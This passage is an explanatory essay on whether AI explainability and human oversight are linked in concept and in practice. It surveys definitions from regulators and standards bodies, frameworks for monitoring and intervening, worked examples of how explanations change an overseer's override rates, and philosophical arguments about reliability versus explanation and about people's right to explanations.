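# Are explainability and human oversight of AI linked, in concept and in practice?

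## What do explainability and human oversight mean, and how could they be linked?

Governments, standards bodies and companies commonly ask for artificial intelligence (AI) systems to be explainable and subject to human oversight. Explainability is the ability to give a particular audience understandable reasons why a system produced an output or behaves as it does. Human oversight means that people deliberately monitor a system, with the power to intervene, to reduce harm. A person who does this is an overseer, and an overseer who decides not to follow an output overrides it.

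Most current AI systems learn from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, so even their developers often cannot explain in ordinary terms how a particular input led to a particular output. Explainability is meant to address this problem. The systems also make mistakes, some of them harmful, which human overseers are meant to address. Overseers seem to need explanations, since it is hard to correct a machine without knowing what it is doing. Whether they do is partly a question of evidence and partly one of how the terms are defined, and people in the field use the terms in conflicting ways.

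### Transparency, interpretability, explainability

Transparency means that the people who deal with a system can get information about it and its outputs, including what data it was trained on, what it is for, who put it into use, and whether AI is involved at all. A bank can publish all of this and still not know why its system turned down a particular applicant.

Interpretability is the narrower technical matter of understanding how a model's inputs and inner workings lead to its outputs. The European Data Protection Supervisor, or EDPS (2025), which enforces data protection rules inside EU institutions, illustrates it in guidance on AI risks with a formula for the price of a property. The price is 100,000, plus 50 for each square metre, plus 10,000 for each room, plus 30,000 times a score for the postal code. Anyone can work out a price by hand and see what drove it. They can also see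 that one extra room adds as much as 200 extra square metres, though EDPS does not mention this. Interpretable models appeal to people who have to check them because an estate agent, for example, would object to that weighting before the formula was ever used.

A neural network that diagnoses pneumonia from chest X-rays offers no such view. A tool called LIME can alter parts of the image, record how the prediction changes and fit a simple model to those changes. This produces a heat map of the regions that mattered most. For EDPS, this is explainability without interpretability, because a radiologist can understand the explanation of a single decision while the model itself stays opaque. The explanation is also post hoc, meaning it is produced after the output, and it may not match the process that led to that output.

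Other bodies define these terms differently. In NIST's *AI RMF 1.0*, the risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, transparency can answer what happened in a system, explainability can answer how the system reached a decision, and interpretability can answer why, including what the decision means to the user. NIST thus uses "explainability" for an account of the mechanism, which is roughly what EDPS calls interpretability. ISO/IEC's *Objectives and approaches for explainability and interpretability* (2025), a specification from the international standards bodies, acknowledges "a certain terminological inconsistency" in the field and uses "explainability" as the umbrella term. It defines explainability as a property that lets "a given human audience" comprehend the reasons for a system's behaviour, which is close to the definition given at the start.

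MIT Sloan's *What is artificial intelligence explainability?* gives a working definition of explainability as a quality that enables users to "understand and trust" how models operate. Including trust in the definition causes a problem for oversight, because an explanation that reveals a model to be unreliable would count as a failure, even though it is exactly the explanation an overseer needs. Explainability therefore has to be judged by whether users understand the model, whether or not they trust it.

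### Of what, to whom and for what purpose

Leue, Bairy and Schwammberger (2026), in *In Terms of Explainability*, compared four earlier definitions and merged them. They define an explanation as information that helps a member of a target group understand a particular thing, in a context and with a goal. Their running example is a smart coffee machine. Bob orders a coffee at the terminal several times, gets nothing and gives up. He later learns from his phone that the order failed because the machine was still cleaning itself. The thing explained is the failed order, the audience is Bob, and the goal is presumably to make him less annoyed. A maintenance worker or a software developer would want to know something else about the same machine.

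It follows that no system is explainable without qualification. *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) calls a system explainable only with respect to certain aspects and a certain group, and only if something or someone can actually produce the explanation, whether the system itself, another system or a human expert. *What goes into an explanation?*, guidance from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office, applies the same idea in practice by advising that an explanation's detail and language should depend on what the recipient already knows.

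An overseer therefore needs reasons for the behaviour she is responsible for, in terms she can use, while she can still act. Bob's explanation was true and clear, but it came too late to get him a coffee. Scope also matters. A local explanation concerns one output, while a global explanation concerns how the model behaves in general. A sentence that tells a refused applicant which facts counted against her may not help a supervisor who suspects that the model misjudges everyone from one district.

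Leue and colleagues' final definition of an explanation requires the information to be provably correct and to improve understanding measurably. They admit that correctness is not strictly necessary for something to be an explanation, but they consider false explanations undesirable. Their requirement suits a coffee machine or a traffic controller, where engineers have a model of the system from which to deduce the explanation. It suits a large neural network much less well, and many of the heat maps now in use would not count as explanations under it. A looser definition that doesn't require correctness is closer to how people talk, but it means that an overseer who has an explanation may not have a correct one.

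The main kinds in use are easy to tell apart:

- Feature importance gives each input a number for how much it contributed to the output; SHAP, a common method that borrows from game theory, calculates the number by considering all possible combinations of inputs.
- A heat map colours the parts of an image that most affected the output.
- Similar examples are known cases that resemble the present one, shown so that a person can compare them.
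- A counterfactual is a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as the extra income with which an applicant would have got the loan.
- Text written by a language model gives reasons in ordinary sentences, which can be fluent and plausible whether or not those reasons played any part in producing the output.

### Monitoring and intervening

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into monitoring and intervening, in a framework developed from a 2025 seminar of researchers in computing, psychology, philosophy and law. Monitoring means continuously observing a system's behaviour and outputs against a benchmark, such as a performance threshold, a legal standard or a professional norm. When monitoring reveals a risk, a person intervenes by correcting an output, halting the process, passing the case to someone else, or retraining or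 redesigning the system. The framework calls oversight deliberate because an organisation has to assign people to it and train them. It judges oversight by whether harms become less likely and less severe, so having a person present is not enough.

Monitoring and intervention need different things. Gaube and colleagues treat monitoring as a signal detection task, in which overseers look for cues that something is wrong and accumulate evidence until it warrants action. The cues must be available, and the overseer must notice them and interpret them correctly. These cues include explanations, system logs, uncertainty estimates, alerts about unusual behaviour and access to the input itself. Intervention needs authority, skill, willingness and an action that is feasible in the time left. Explanations therefore matter for monitoring but do little for intervention. *On the Quest for Effectiveness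 in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) makes a similar division. Of its four conditions for effective oversight, only epistemic access (knowing enough about the system, its output and the situation to see when to step in) concerns knowledge.

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that approving every output does not by itself make a person an overseer. Someone is "in the loop" if the process cannot yield a decision without her, and "on the loop" if the process runs by default but she can prevent, change or override the result. Oversight, for them, consists of being on the loop, prepared to intervene and actually able to do so. A clerk who clicks "approve" on everything is therefore in the loop without overseeing the system. An operator who watches attentively all day and finds no reason to step in does oversee it, because she would have corrected a defective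 output. One person can hold both roles, such as a radiologist who must sign each report and also check the machine's contribution to it, but Baum and Laux warn that this invites conflicts of interest and automation bias.

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's output even when there is evidence against it. According to EDPS's *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), if a person accepts an output mainly because an automated system made it, the decision is in effect automated, no matter who signs it off. The opposite of automation bias is appropriate reliance, which means following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong.

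Overseers vary too. In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), they are typically domain experts, who can judge whether an output is accurate, or people specially trained to detect AI failures. The system's operator may be neither. *Secure human oversight of AI* (2025) treats such an operator as a user, with separate staff doing the overseeing. A doctor can compare a heat map with her own reading of the image, while a specialist in AI failures who cannot read the image may get more from a chart of error rates.

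Gaube and colleagues distinguish three levels of oversight and apply them to a hospital that uses an AI tool on head CT scans. The tool looks for bleeding and other acute findings, moves suspect scans up the queue, and shows the radiologist its probability scores and heat maps.

Real-time oversight concerns single outputs and aims to stop harm before it happens. Here the reporting radiologist compares the tool's output with the image, the patient's history and earlier scans, and can ignore or override it. Systemic oversight concerns many cases and aims to prevent future harm. Senior radiologists, safety staff and system designers review alert rates, clusters of overrides and signs of drifting performance, perhaps every week or month, and can recalibrate the model, restrict it to certain patients or suspend it. Compliance oversight enforces law and contracts. Regulators, compliance officers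 and accreditation bodies read audits and incident reports, and can demand retraining or withdraw the tool's certification.

For real-time oversight in this case, Gaube and colleagues list heat maps, bounding boxes and confidence indicators, which should make inaccurate outputs easier to identify, though they also list misleading heat maps among the ways these tools can fail. For systemic oversight they list performance dashboards, audit logs, case replay and collected incident reports, and for compliance they list tools such as certification records and audit trails. Neither of these last two lists includes explanations of single outputs. A safety officer who finds that false alarms doubled after a software update has good grounds to suspend the tool, even if nobody can tell her why it flagged any one scan. So the radiologist may need explanations for oversight even if the safety officer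 in the same hospital does not.

### Five possible links

People who say explainability and oversight are linked may mean one of several things, and evidence for one often doesn't support another.

*Explanation is necessary for oversight.* On this view, nobody can oversee a system effectively without explanations. A single clear case of effective oversight without them would refute the general claim, but a narrower version could still be true for a particular level, task or kind of explanation.

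*Explanation is sufficient for effective oversight.* Few people would defend this claim stated this plainly, because an overseer may understand an error and still lack the authority to correct it. But an organisation that adds heat maps to a screen and considers its oversight duty met is acting on a similar assumption.

*They are complements.* Each makes the other more valuable. NIST comes close to this view when it says that people can monitor explainable systems more easily. Complements can each be worth having alone, so this claim is weaker than the claim that one is necessary for the other.

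*They are substitutes.* Each makes the other less valuable. If experts have read and tested a simple formula before anyone uses it, a person watching its outputs may have little left to catch. A hospital that checks every output against an independent test might care less about the model's reasons. In the best-known survey on the subject, a 2025 panel of 30 experts considered whether effective oversight reduces the need for explainability. Most rejected that idea, but the two could still be linked in other ways.

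*They are independent.* Neither changes the value of the other. This is most plausible where the explanation and the oversight serve different people. The ICO, for instance, holds that an organisation's transparency duties to the people it makes decisions about still apply when a human is in the loop.

A little notation makes the middle of this range precise. Let V(E,O) be the harm avoided with both explanations and oversight, V(E) and V(O) the harm avoided with one of them alone, and V(0) the harm avoided with neither. The two are complements if

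V(E,O) − V(O) > V(E) − V(0),

that is, if explanations add more where there is an overseer than where there is none. They are substitutes if the inequality points the other way, and independent if the two sides are equal. Necessity in its strict form is a separate condition, V(O) = V(0): oversight without explanations avoids no harm whatever.

Explainability and human oversight are often called "inseparable". Taken literally, this is the strongest claim about how they are linked, because it means that neither can exist without the other. Whether oversight requires explainability is a serious question, but the definitions alone show that explainability does not require oversight, since the property formula is explainable whether or not anybody is watching what it does. People who use the word probably mean that a responsible organisation ought to have both. That may well be a good recommendation,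 but it does not imply that either is impossible without the other.

Keeping the claims apart also removes some apparent contradictions. In its November 2025 guidance, EDPS puts interpretability and explainability under the heading "sine qua non", as prerequisites for institutions that must answer for their use of personal data. In its September 2025 paper on human oversight, EDPS lists the belief that transparency and explainable AI improve oversight among the flawed assumptions, because a coherent explanation can give false confidence in exactly the cases the system is poorly equipped to handle. A prerequisite need not be a guarantee, so EDPS can hold both positions. Gaube and colleagues take similar positions within one paper, writing that explainability, among other technical aids, "may be" a prerequisite for effective oversight, and later that explanations do not guarantee understanding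 or reliable intervention.

### One hundred cases

An invented example shows how explanations can change an overseer's work, and why the result is easy to misread. An AI system judges 100 yes/no cases and gets 90 right. An overseer sees every output and may override it. Because there are only two answers, each override either corrects an error or introduces one.

Without explanations, the overseer overrides 5% of the right outputs and 30% of the wrong ones. In a batch of 100, she wrongly overrides on average 4.5 of the 90 right outputs and corrects 3 of the 10 wrong ones, so 88.5 cases end up right. Now suppose she gets explanations that she can check against the facts of the case. She then overrides 2% of the right outputs and 50% of the wrong ones, and 93.2 cases end up right. Suppose instead that the explanations are merely persuasive, making every output sound reasonable and giving her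 nothing to check. She then overrides only 1% of the right outputs and 5% of the wrong ones, and 89.6 cases end up right.

| | Right answers spoiled | Errors corrected | Errors missed | Right in the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI system alone | 0 | 0 | 10 | 90 |
| Overseer, no explanations | 4.5 | 3 | 7 | 88.5 |
| Overseer, checkable explanations | 1.8 | 5 | 5 | 93.2 |
| Overseer, persuasive explanations | 0.9 | 0.5 | 9.5 | 89.6 |

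In the last column, accuracy is 1.1 points higher with persuasive explanations than with none. But the overseer now catches only one error in twenty, down from three in ten, so she barely functions as a safeguard. Accuracy rises only because she interferes less with a machine that is usually right, and it would rise slightly more if she were removed altogether.

A measure from signal detection theory, d′ ("d-prime"), shows this. It converts the two override rates into positions on a normal curve and takes the distance between them, so an overseer who overrides right and wrong outputs equally often scores zero. She scores about 1.1 without explanations, 2.1 with checkable ones and 0.7 with persuasive ones. With persuasive explanations, she is worse at telling good outputs from bad than with none, even though the accuracy figure is higher.

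How far the accuracy figure misleads depends on how good the system is. If the system is right with probability *p*, an overseer who overrides a share *f* of right outputs and a share *h* of wrong ones produces a final accuracy of

*p*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *p*)*h*.

She improves on the machine only if *h*/*f* is greater than *p*/(1 − *p*), which is 9 for a system that is right 90% of the time. Her ratio is 6 without explanations, 25 with checkable ones and 5 with persuasive ones, so she improves accuracy only with checkable explanations. If the system is right 70% of the time and her override rates stay the same, persuasive explanations become worse than none, as she reaches 70.8% accuracy with them and 75.5% without explanations. The switch comes at a system accuracy of about 86%. Above that level, an experiment that reports only final accuracy will favour persuasive explanations over none, even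 though they lead the overseer to catch fewer errors.

Final accuracy can also mislead anyone trying to decide whether explanations and oversight are complements. With no overseer to act on them, explanations leave the score at 90. With an overseer, the checkable kind adds 4.7 points and the persuasive kind adds 1.1, so both look like complements to oversight. But errors corrected rise by 2 with the checkable kind and fall by 2.5 with the persuasive kind. *Challenges of Human Oversight* (Langer, Dachselt and colleagues), the report of the seminar behind the three-level framework, lists the detection and overriding of erroneous outputs as separate measures alongside long-term performance. To show whether oversight improved, a study of explanations has to report at least the two override rates separately.

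## Can a person oversee an AI system without explanations of its outputs?

*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* argues that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions. She needs causal power, which is the ability to change what the system does or the effects it has, so a stop button that doesn't work is not enough. She needs epistemic access, or sufficient knowledge of her situation. She needs self-control, which someone may lose after hours of watching driverless cars behave perfectly. She also needs fitting intentions, since a racist who oversees a university's admissions software could use the override button to do harm. The first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for the outcome, so on this account an overseer who could not have known that something was wrong is not to blame for missing it.

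By definition, epistemic access only has to be "sufficient", so an overseer may be unsure or even ignorant about parts of the situation as long as she knows enough to reduce the risk. Sterz and colleagues list eleven things that usually help, including training, expertise in the field, motivation and a filter that selects which outputs to review. Explainable AI falls under only one of the eleven, which also includes log files. The definition therefore doesn't require an explanation. Whether an overseer can do without one depends on what other ways she has of knowing when to step in.

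### Error rates, confidence scores and known weaknesses

The most obvious alternative to an explanation is the system's error rate, but a person can't tell from an error rate which outputs are wrong. Suppose a doctor and an AI system each answer yes or no, the doctor is right 80% of the time and the system 90%, and they make their mistakes independently. They will disagree in 26% of cases, made up of 18% in which the system is right and 8% in which the doctor is. So when they disagree, the system is right 69% of the time. A doctor who knows only the two accuracy figures does best by never overriding the system, in which case there is no reason to have her review individual outputs.

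A confidence score can help a doctor decide when to override an AI system, even if she learns nothing about how it reached its answer. Suppose that when the system reports 60% confidence, it is in fact right 60% of the time, while the doctor is right in 80% of the same cases. If there are only two possible answers and their errors are independent, she is right in 73% of their disagreements, so she should override the system. Known weaknesses can be used in the same way. If tests have shown that the system is right only 60% of the time on images from portable scanners, she has reason to doubt its output on those images.

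Conformal prediction, which Sterz and colleagues count among the encouraging results on oversight, divides decisions between a system and a person according to how uncertain the system is. The system gives a set of answers that is guaranteed to contain the right one at least, say, 90% of the time. To meet that guarantee, developers test the system on cases with known answers and set a cutoff for how likely the system must rate an answer to include it. The system decides by itself when the set has one answer, and a person chooses when it has several. On some tasks, the person and the system together are more accurate if the person may choose only from the set.

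The guarantee only holds on average, though. If 90% of patients are adults and the set contains the right answer for 93% of them, it could contain the right answer for as few as 63% of children and the overall figure would still be 90%. When a set contains only one answer and that answer is wrong, no human sees it before it takes effect.

All these aids are reliable only if new cases resemble those used to test the system and the tests measured the right thing. A neural network for predicting deaths from pneumonia shows how the second condition can fail. It was more accurate than its rivals, but it rated patients with asthma as less likely to die than other patients. They did die less often in the hospital records, because doctors sent them straight to intensive care. If a hospital had used the scores to decide whom to send home, it would have put patients with asthma in danger. Neither an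 error rate nor a confidence score would have revealed the problem, because the predictions matched the records. Anyone who could see that asthma lowered the score would have spotted it.

The network was right about what it predicted, which was the risk of death under the usual care. A hospital should test a system for the decision it means to make, but someone must first notice that this decision calls for a different prediction. A doctor might have noticed from the outputs alone after seeing enough oddly low scores. An explanation would have let her notice sooner, possibly in time to save some patients.

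### Checking the output itself

A person can easily check some outputs without knowing how they were produced. Finding two whole numbers greater than 1 that multiply to 8,051 takes a while by hand, but if a machine proposes 83 and 97, a person can quickly confirm the answer by multiplying them.

A person can check a mathematical proof written by an AI system without knowing how the system found it. The theorem and its proof have to be written in a formal language, so that a program called a proof checker can go through the proof line by line. The checker accepts a line only if it follows from the axioms or from earlier lines by a fixed rule. The overseer doesn't need to know why the system tried that approach, or how many others failed. She does need to trust the checker, whose core is usually small enough for experts to examine. She also has to confirm that the formal statement matches the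 theorem the mathematician had in mind, because the checker will also accept a valid proof of the wrong statement.

A proof from an AI system explains why the theorem is true, but not why the system produced that proof. *Justifiability and AI* (Babic, Cohen and Savulescu, 2026) separates the two with terms from the philosophy of action. A motivating reason is what actually moved someone to act, while a normative reason justifies the act, whether or not it moved anyone. The proof gives the overseer only normative reasons, which are enough for her purpose. Explainability concerns motivating reasons, so a checked proof is a clear case of oversight without explainability, and it refutes the claim that oversight always needs explanations of why a system produced its outputs.

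Few tasks come with a ready-made way to check the outputs, so people usually check them by redoing the work. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* describes workshops in which twelve people with grading experience had 20 minutes to oversee an AI system that had graded 82 student answers, or less than 15 seconds per answer. Most of them began by grading every answer themselves and comparing the results. They soon found this inefficient, because an AI grader saves no labour if a person has to regrade everything. They then proposed looking only at answers with full marks or none, unusual answers, and students whom the system had narrowly failed.

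When the four groups designed their own screens, three asked for confidence scores, and three wanted the system to highlight the parts of an answer that determined the grade. These highlights are explanations, but the graders could use them to check grades faster, by looking at the highlighted parts and judging for themselves whether the student deserved the points.

Some decisions cannot be checked at all. Babic and colleagues discuss a model that decides who receives a scarce donor organ. Surgeons can find out later whether the recipient lived, but no later fact will show whether that patient should have come first, because the answer depends on how much weight urgency, waiting time and expected benefit deserve. Buijsman (2026) similarly argues in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* that accuracy is hard to define for social and evaluative decisions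 in general, largely because the output changes the situation it is about. For example, a patient may die partly because the model ranked her low.

An overseer of a system that allocates organs has no error rate to go by, so she has to judge whether the factors it uses and their weights are defensible. Babic and colleagues think she can do this without an explanation of the model, by asking whether anyone could justify the resulting pattern of allocation. They imagine an otherwise fair and fully transparent rule that cuts the chances of any patient who drives a red sports car by a tenth. People who learned of this would trust the rule less, so transparency does not guarantee trust.

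But for an overseer, who isn't there to trust the rule, the example strongly supports transparency, because she can find the flaw by reading the rule. If the rule were opaque, she could still find the flaw by comparing the outcomes of patients who drive red sports cars with everyone else's, but she would first have to think of that comparison.

### The argument that reliability is enough

Doctors have long used treatments without knowing how they work. They prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieved pain, and researchers still do not fully understand paracetamol. People trust such drugs because of trials and the institutions that oversee them. Plausible explanations have also led doctors to harm patients. Surgeons performed radical mastectomies for decades on the theory that removing more tissue would stop breast cancer from returning, until trials showed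 that less drastic operations worked as well.

The philosopher Alex John London argued from this record in 2019 that accuracy should come before explainability. In the passage that Buijsman quotes, London calls it unwarranted to prioritize explainability where doctors do not know the underlying causes, because patients could go undiagnosed or have unnecessary tests. He also sees no reason to hold machines to a higher standard than humans, who are not very good at explaining their own decisions either.

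Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, give this position a theory, which they call computational reliabilism. A doctor is justified in believing a system's result if a reliable process produced it, that is, one that gives trustworthy results most of the time. Their example is an imaginary system called dose-AI that calculates doses of chemotherapy. The evidence that it is reliable comes from outside the algorithm and is of four kinds:

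- Developers compare its results with known solutions and with experimental data.
- They test whether a result reflects the core features of the model or is an artefact of, for instance, a poor simplification.
- They look at the record of earlier successes and failures.
- Experts judge the system and what it produces.

Overseeing a system without explanations requires much more than a good test score. In Buijsman's example, a system that rates people's criminality from photographs of their faces might score well and still fail, because experts know that the shape of a face does not indicate criminality. An overseer can see this without looking inside the model, but has to know what goes into it. Reliability can also vary from place to place. Durán and Jongsma mention that IBM's Watson for Oncology was not equally reliable in a New York cancer centre and a Copenhagen hospital, so an overseer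 in Copenhagen needs figures from Copenhagen. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote treats the opacity of medical models as a problem insofar as it stops a model from working reliably in new settings, or stops doctors and machines from deciding well together.

Durán and Jongsma also doubt that explanation tools explain. Suppose a second program produces a heat map to show what the first program was doing. The user has no proof that the map matches the first program's workings, and the second program may be just as opaque as the first. This is a good reason not to take heat maps at face value, but it does not rule out explanation tools in general, since by Durán and Jongsma's own standard a user can be justified in believing an opaque program's output. If testing can make dose-AI trustworthy, it could do the same for a tool that explains dose-AI. For example, one could blank out the region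 that the heat map marks as decisive and see whether the output changes. Durán and Jongsma waver on whether transparency is needed, writing that reliabilism does not require it and some pages later calling it "necessary, although not sufficient" for establishing reliability.

Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor who is justified in believing a reliable system's result may still not be justified in acting on it. If the system warns that a premature baby is likely to develop sepsis, one doctor might give antibiotics at once, while another might wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects. Both believe the warning and are putting safety first. Durán and Jongsma therefore want humans to stay in the loop to decide what to do about results they cannot explain.

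*Against Interpretability* (Krishnan, 2020) questions the demand for interpretable AI systems. It argues that people want interpretability as a means to other goals, such as justified decisions or the absence of discrimination, and that there may be other ways to achieve them. An account of what happens inside a network may also be the wrong kind of thing to justify a decision. Pedeferri's (2021) summary of the paper reports Krishnan's comparison with a person who, when asked to justify an answer, describes how their neurons are firing.

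According to Buijsman, Krishnan takes up three problems that interpretability is supposed to solve: justification, discrimination, and disagreement between human and machine. For justification, her answer is again reliability. For discrimination, she recommends looking at results. An overseer who knows how often a bank's system turns away good borrowers in each district can find a bias without looking inside the model, though it is difficult to know who the good borrowers were if the bank never lent to them. For disagreements, Krishnan suggests that it is enough to know which features the system considered, which is plausible. A radiologist who knows that the system never saw the patient's earlier scans has a good reason to prefer her own view when those scans matter, because she knows that this isn't the average case in the earlier arithmetic.

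Babic and colleagues also compare overseeing an AI system to hearing an appeal. An appeal judge checks whether the trial judge made errors and gave sound reasons, without trying to find out what really motivated the decision. But this depends on the trial judge having given reasons, and some AI systems output only a probability score. Someone would then have to supply the reasons, and if the overseer does it herself, she may find it about as easy to justify a wrong output as a right one.

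### Buijsman's reply

Buijsman agrees with his opponents that the test is whether outcomes improve, but argues that they should apply it to the final decisions, not just to the AI system's outputs. In high-stakes work, a person usually makes the decision after seeing the system's output, so the accuracy of the decisions also depends on which outputs that person overrides, as in the hundred invented cases.

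People are bad at judging when to override an AI system. In one experiment Buijsman cites, an 86% accurate tool made people no better at spotting fake hotel reviews, because they mostly stuck to their first answers. In another, recruiters did worse with a more accurate tool than with a less accurate one, apparently because they put in less effort. So a hospital that buys a 95% accurate system does not know how accurate the diagnoses made with it will be.

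Buijsman argues that explanations would help with both failures. Someone who can see that the system picked up the right features has grounds to follow it when she would otherwise stick to her own view. And if the system's reasons are quick to check, she is less tempted to accept every output unchecked. He adds that people would hardly bother to give and weigh reasons in important matters if doing so did not improve their decisions. This last argument is weak, because people also give reasons to be polite, to win arguments or to avoid blame.

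Buijsman's other argument is that somebody has to find out why a mistake happened to stop it from happening again. Often the pattern of outputs is enough. When Tesla's driving software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the motorway, people could guess why without a heat map. Subtler errors are harder to diagnose from outside, and an engineer who knows the cause could attempt a more precise repair. Buijsman concedes that this may be partly wishful thinking, because for now the main remedy is to retrain the model on more or different data, whatever the cause. Newer techniques can find and alter the parts of a network behind a particular behaviour, but the alterations sometimes have unintended effects.

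Defenders of reliability who care about method should also accept the point about the final decision, since they can ask for trials that test doctor and system together and measure patients' health. Drug trials already work that way. Buijsman's evidence does not show that explanations would solve the problem. If people make an accurate system's results worse, one could give them better confidence scores, train them, or take them out of the process, and on outcomes alone the last option may look best. Buijsman has further objections to that option, but they rest on the rights of the people affected. He also grants that if an opaque system still leads to better results, the argument from outcomes gives no reason to reject it.

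### What evidence could refute him?

Buijsman admits that the experimental evidence is awkward for his view. When researchers show people feature importance scores or counterfactuals, their reliance on the system and their overall performance improve little or not at all. But the people in these studies also do no better on common tests of understanding, such as predicting what the system will output for a new case. On most philosophical accounts, someone who has grasped an explanation can predict better. Buijsman infers that current methods do not yet explain the system's outputs, and that the experiments therefore show little about the effects of real understanding.

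Buijsman's test of understanding is how well people can predict the system, which does not depend on whether an explanation helps them. Without a separate test like this, the argument could easily become impossible to refute, because any explanation that didn't help could be dismissed as not a real one. The test also lets us say in advance what each result of an experiment would mean, provided the experiment measures both how well people predict the system and how well they tell its right outputs from its wrong ones.

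| With explanations, do people predict the system better? | Do they tell right outputs from wrong ones better? | What this would mean for Buijsman's claim |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Supports it |
| Yes | No | Counts against it |
| No | Yes | The help came from something other than understanding the system |
| No | No | Leaves it open |

Most of the studies Buijsman describes belong in the bottom row. They fit his view that the methods failed to explain, but they fit equally well the view that explanations don't help overseers. A result in the second row would count against him. An experimenter could use a model simple enough that people certainly understand it, such as a property formula with three terms, confirm that they can predict its prices, and then test whether they notice the houses it gets badly wrong. If they understood the formula but repeatedly missed the errors, across different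 tasks, it would be hard to keep attributing the failures to poor explanations. Buijsman could answer that understanding involves more than prediction, but he would then need to specify another test of understanding before seeing its results.

His best positive evidence may belong in the third row, as evidence for checkable outputs more than for explainable systems. In a few studies, explanations suited to the task reduced over-reliance and improved performance, and he says they did so by making the system easier to check. In another study, people who saw a chatbot's explanations along with its answers to reasoning puzzles relied on it less than people who saw only the answers. An explanation of a puzzle's solution shows why the answer is right, and someone can follow it without learning anything about the chatbot.

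### Explaining the decision instead of the system

If current methods do not explain AI systems, a strict demand for explainability would keep AI out of high-stakes work altogether, which Buijsman doesn't want. He proposes that a human should be able to explain the final decision without referring to the AI, even where nobody can explain the AI itself. To make this possible, designers should keep the system's output well separated from the human's decision. He gives three examples.

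In the first, a system for patients with suspected sepsis suggests hypotheses and the tests that would do most to narrow them down, but leaves the diagnosis to the doctor. She bases it on test results that she knows how to read, and can defend it on those grounds. This limits the danger of over-reliance, but moves some of it to the choice of tests. A doctor can explain what the tests showed and still not know why nobody ordered a different one. Buijsman acknowledges this by assuming that doctors will keep their skill at choosing tests.

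The second example comes from breast cancer screening, where two radiologists normally read each mammogram. A Swedish study replaced one of them with an AI system that worked independently, so its output could not sway the remaining radiologist. A flag from either was enough to recall the woman for more tests. Screening took less work and found more cancers. But when only the AI system flags a woman, she is recalled for a reason that no human can give. Buijsman himself calls recall a high-stakes decision because false alarms can have very serious consequences. The example meets his standard for the diagnosis, which a doctor makes afterwards, but hardly for the recall.

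The third is a health insurer whose system automatically pays claims that score above a threshold. An employee judges all other claims without AI assistance and pays a sizeable share of them. Every refusal is therefore made by a person who can explain it. No person makes the automatic payments, which Buijsman justifies by the system's reliability, with regular checks on accuracy. Here he uses his opponents' argument, but for decisions that no claimant has a reason to contest. The review *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* sets a different limit for medicine. It finds the case against autonomous black boxes compelling, but not the case against all medical AI that lacks explainability.

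This proposal leaves less for an overseer of single outputs to do. The insurance employee makes her own decision and never has to work out why the system gave a low score, so she isn't correcting it. The system's overseers are the people who check its payments in bulk, and they can work from error rates. Explanations still matter, but only the human's decision needs one, and the human can give it.

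The proposal counts against the most common arrangement, in which a system recommends a decision and a person accepts or rejects it. Dose-AI would fail because its output is the very dose that the doctor has to prescribe. A system that advises a bank to refuse a loan, or one that scores job candidates for a recruiter, would also fail, however accurate it is. Buijsman treats this as a strong reason to look for another design but does not call for a ban.

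Using the hospital tool to move suspect head CT scans up the queue is probably acceptable, because the radiologist still reads each scan herself. Showing her the tool's estimated probability of a bleed is acceptable only after she has recorded her own reading.

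## Does explainability matter for reasons other than oversight?

An insurance employee who refuses a claim can explain the refusal because she made the decision herself. She gives the explanation to the claimant, who isn't overseeing anything. If an overseer caught and corrected every wrong AI output, and people in the claimant's position would still lack something important without explanations, then explainability has a value that oversight cannot replace.

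### Planning around the rules

In *AI, Opacity, and Personal Autonomy*, Vaassen (2022) imagines a government that uses an opaque system called GOV-1 to fill its jobs. GOV-1 uses applicants' answers to a questionnaire to pick candidates better than any team of humans or rival system could. It is fair, applicants can have their case reconsidered without AI, and the government takes responsibility for any mistakes. But nobody knows how GOV-1 weighs the answers. A student who wants a government job can't tell whether to work for higher grades, study abroad or keep her role in the student union, or how much to give up for any of them. Vaassen concludes that GOV-1 undermines the student's autonomy, meaning her ability to shape her life according to her own goals.

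Better oversight would not help the student, because GOV-1 has made no mistake. She also needs the explanation years before she applies, when there is no output for an overseer to review.

She needs fairly little. On Vaassen's account, a system is transparent to someone to the extent that they understand what causes its outputs, which means knowing how changes in the input would change the result. This doesn't require examining the model's internals. If the government let students fill in the questionnaire as often as they liked and see the verdict each time, they could learn much of this by trial and error.

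In *The Right to Explanation*, Vredenburgh (2022) describes what she calls informed self-advocacy, which consists of planning, representing one's interests to the people who make the rules, and holding decision-makers to account for mistakes or unfairness. She argues that people have a right to explanations from an institution that has power over them if they cannot realistically avoid it. One of her examples is a teacher-rating system that Washington, D.C. introduced in 2009. The city fired some teachers partly because of their ratings, and they could not find anyone to tell them why.

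To plan, people need a causal explanation, such as what they generally have to do to qualify for a loan. To influence a rule or object to a decision, they need to know the rule and the main reasons for it. Even if a perfect overseer made sure every rule was applied correctly, people might still want a say in what the rules are. The teachers, for example, could have accepted that the city calculated their ratings correctly and still have objected to what it was measuring.

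In medicine, the person affected often helps to make the decision. Buijsman quotes Chan (2023), who holds that respect for patients' dignity and autonomy "requires being able to explain medical diagnosis or treatment recommendation." Without explanations, the argument goes, people can't anticipate how to present their case, and they find it harder to contest a result. Suppose a system recommends throat surgery because surgery gives the best chance of surviving five years. A patient who would accept a somewhat lower chance to keep her voice needs to know what the system was maximising, even if her doctor has checked the recommendation and found nothing wrong with it. But she could learn the system's goal without learning how it reached its output, so the example supports a weaker requirement than Chan's.

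### Reasons for the public

In *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, Lazar (2022) argues that governments and companies exercise political power when they use opaque systems to allocate welfare, police online speech and inform bail decisions. Even when they use this power for good ends, they must follow proper procedures and have the right to use it. Lazar argues that citizens must be able to find out whether both conditions hold.

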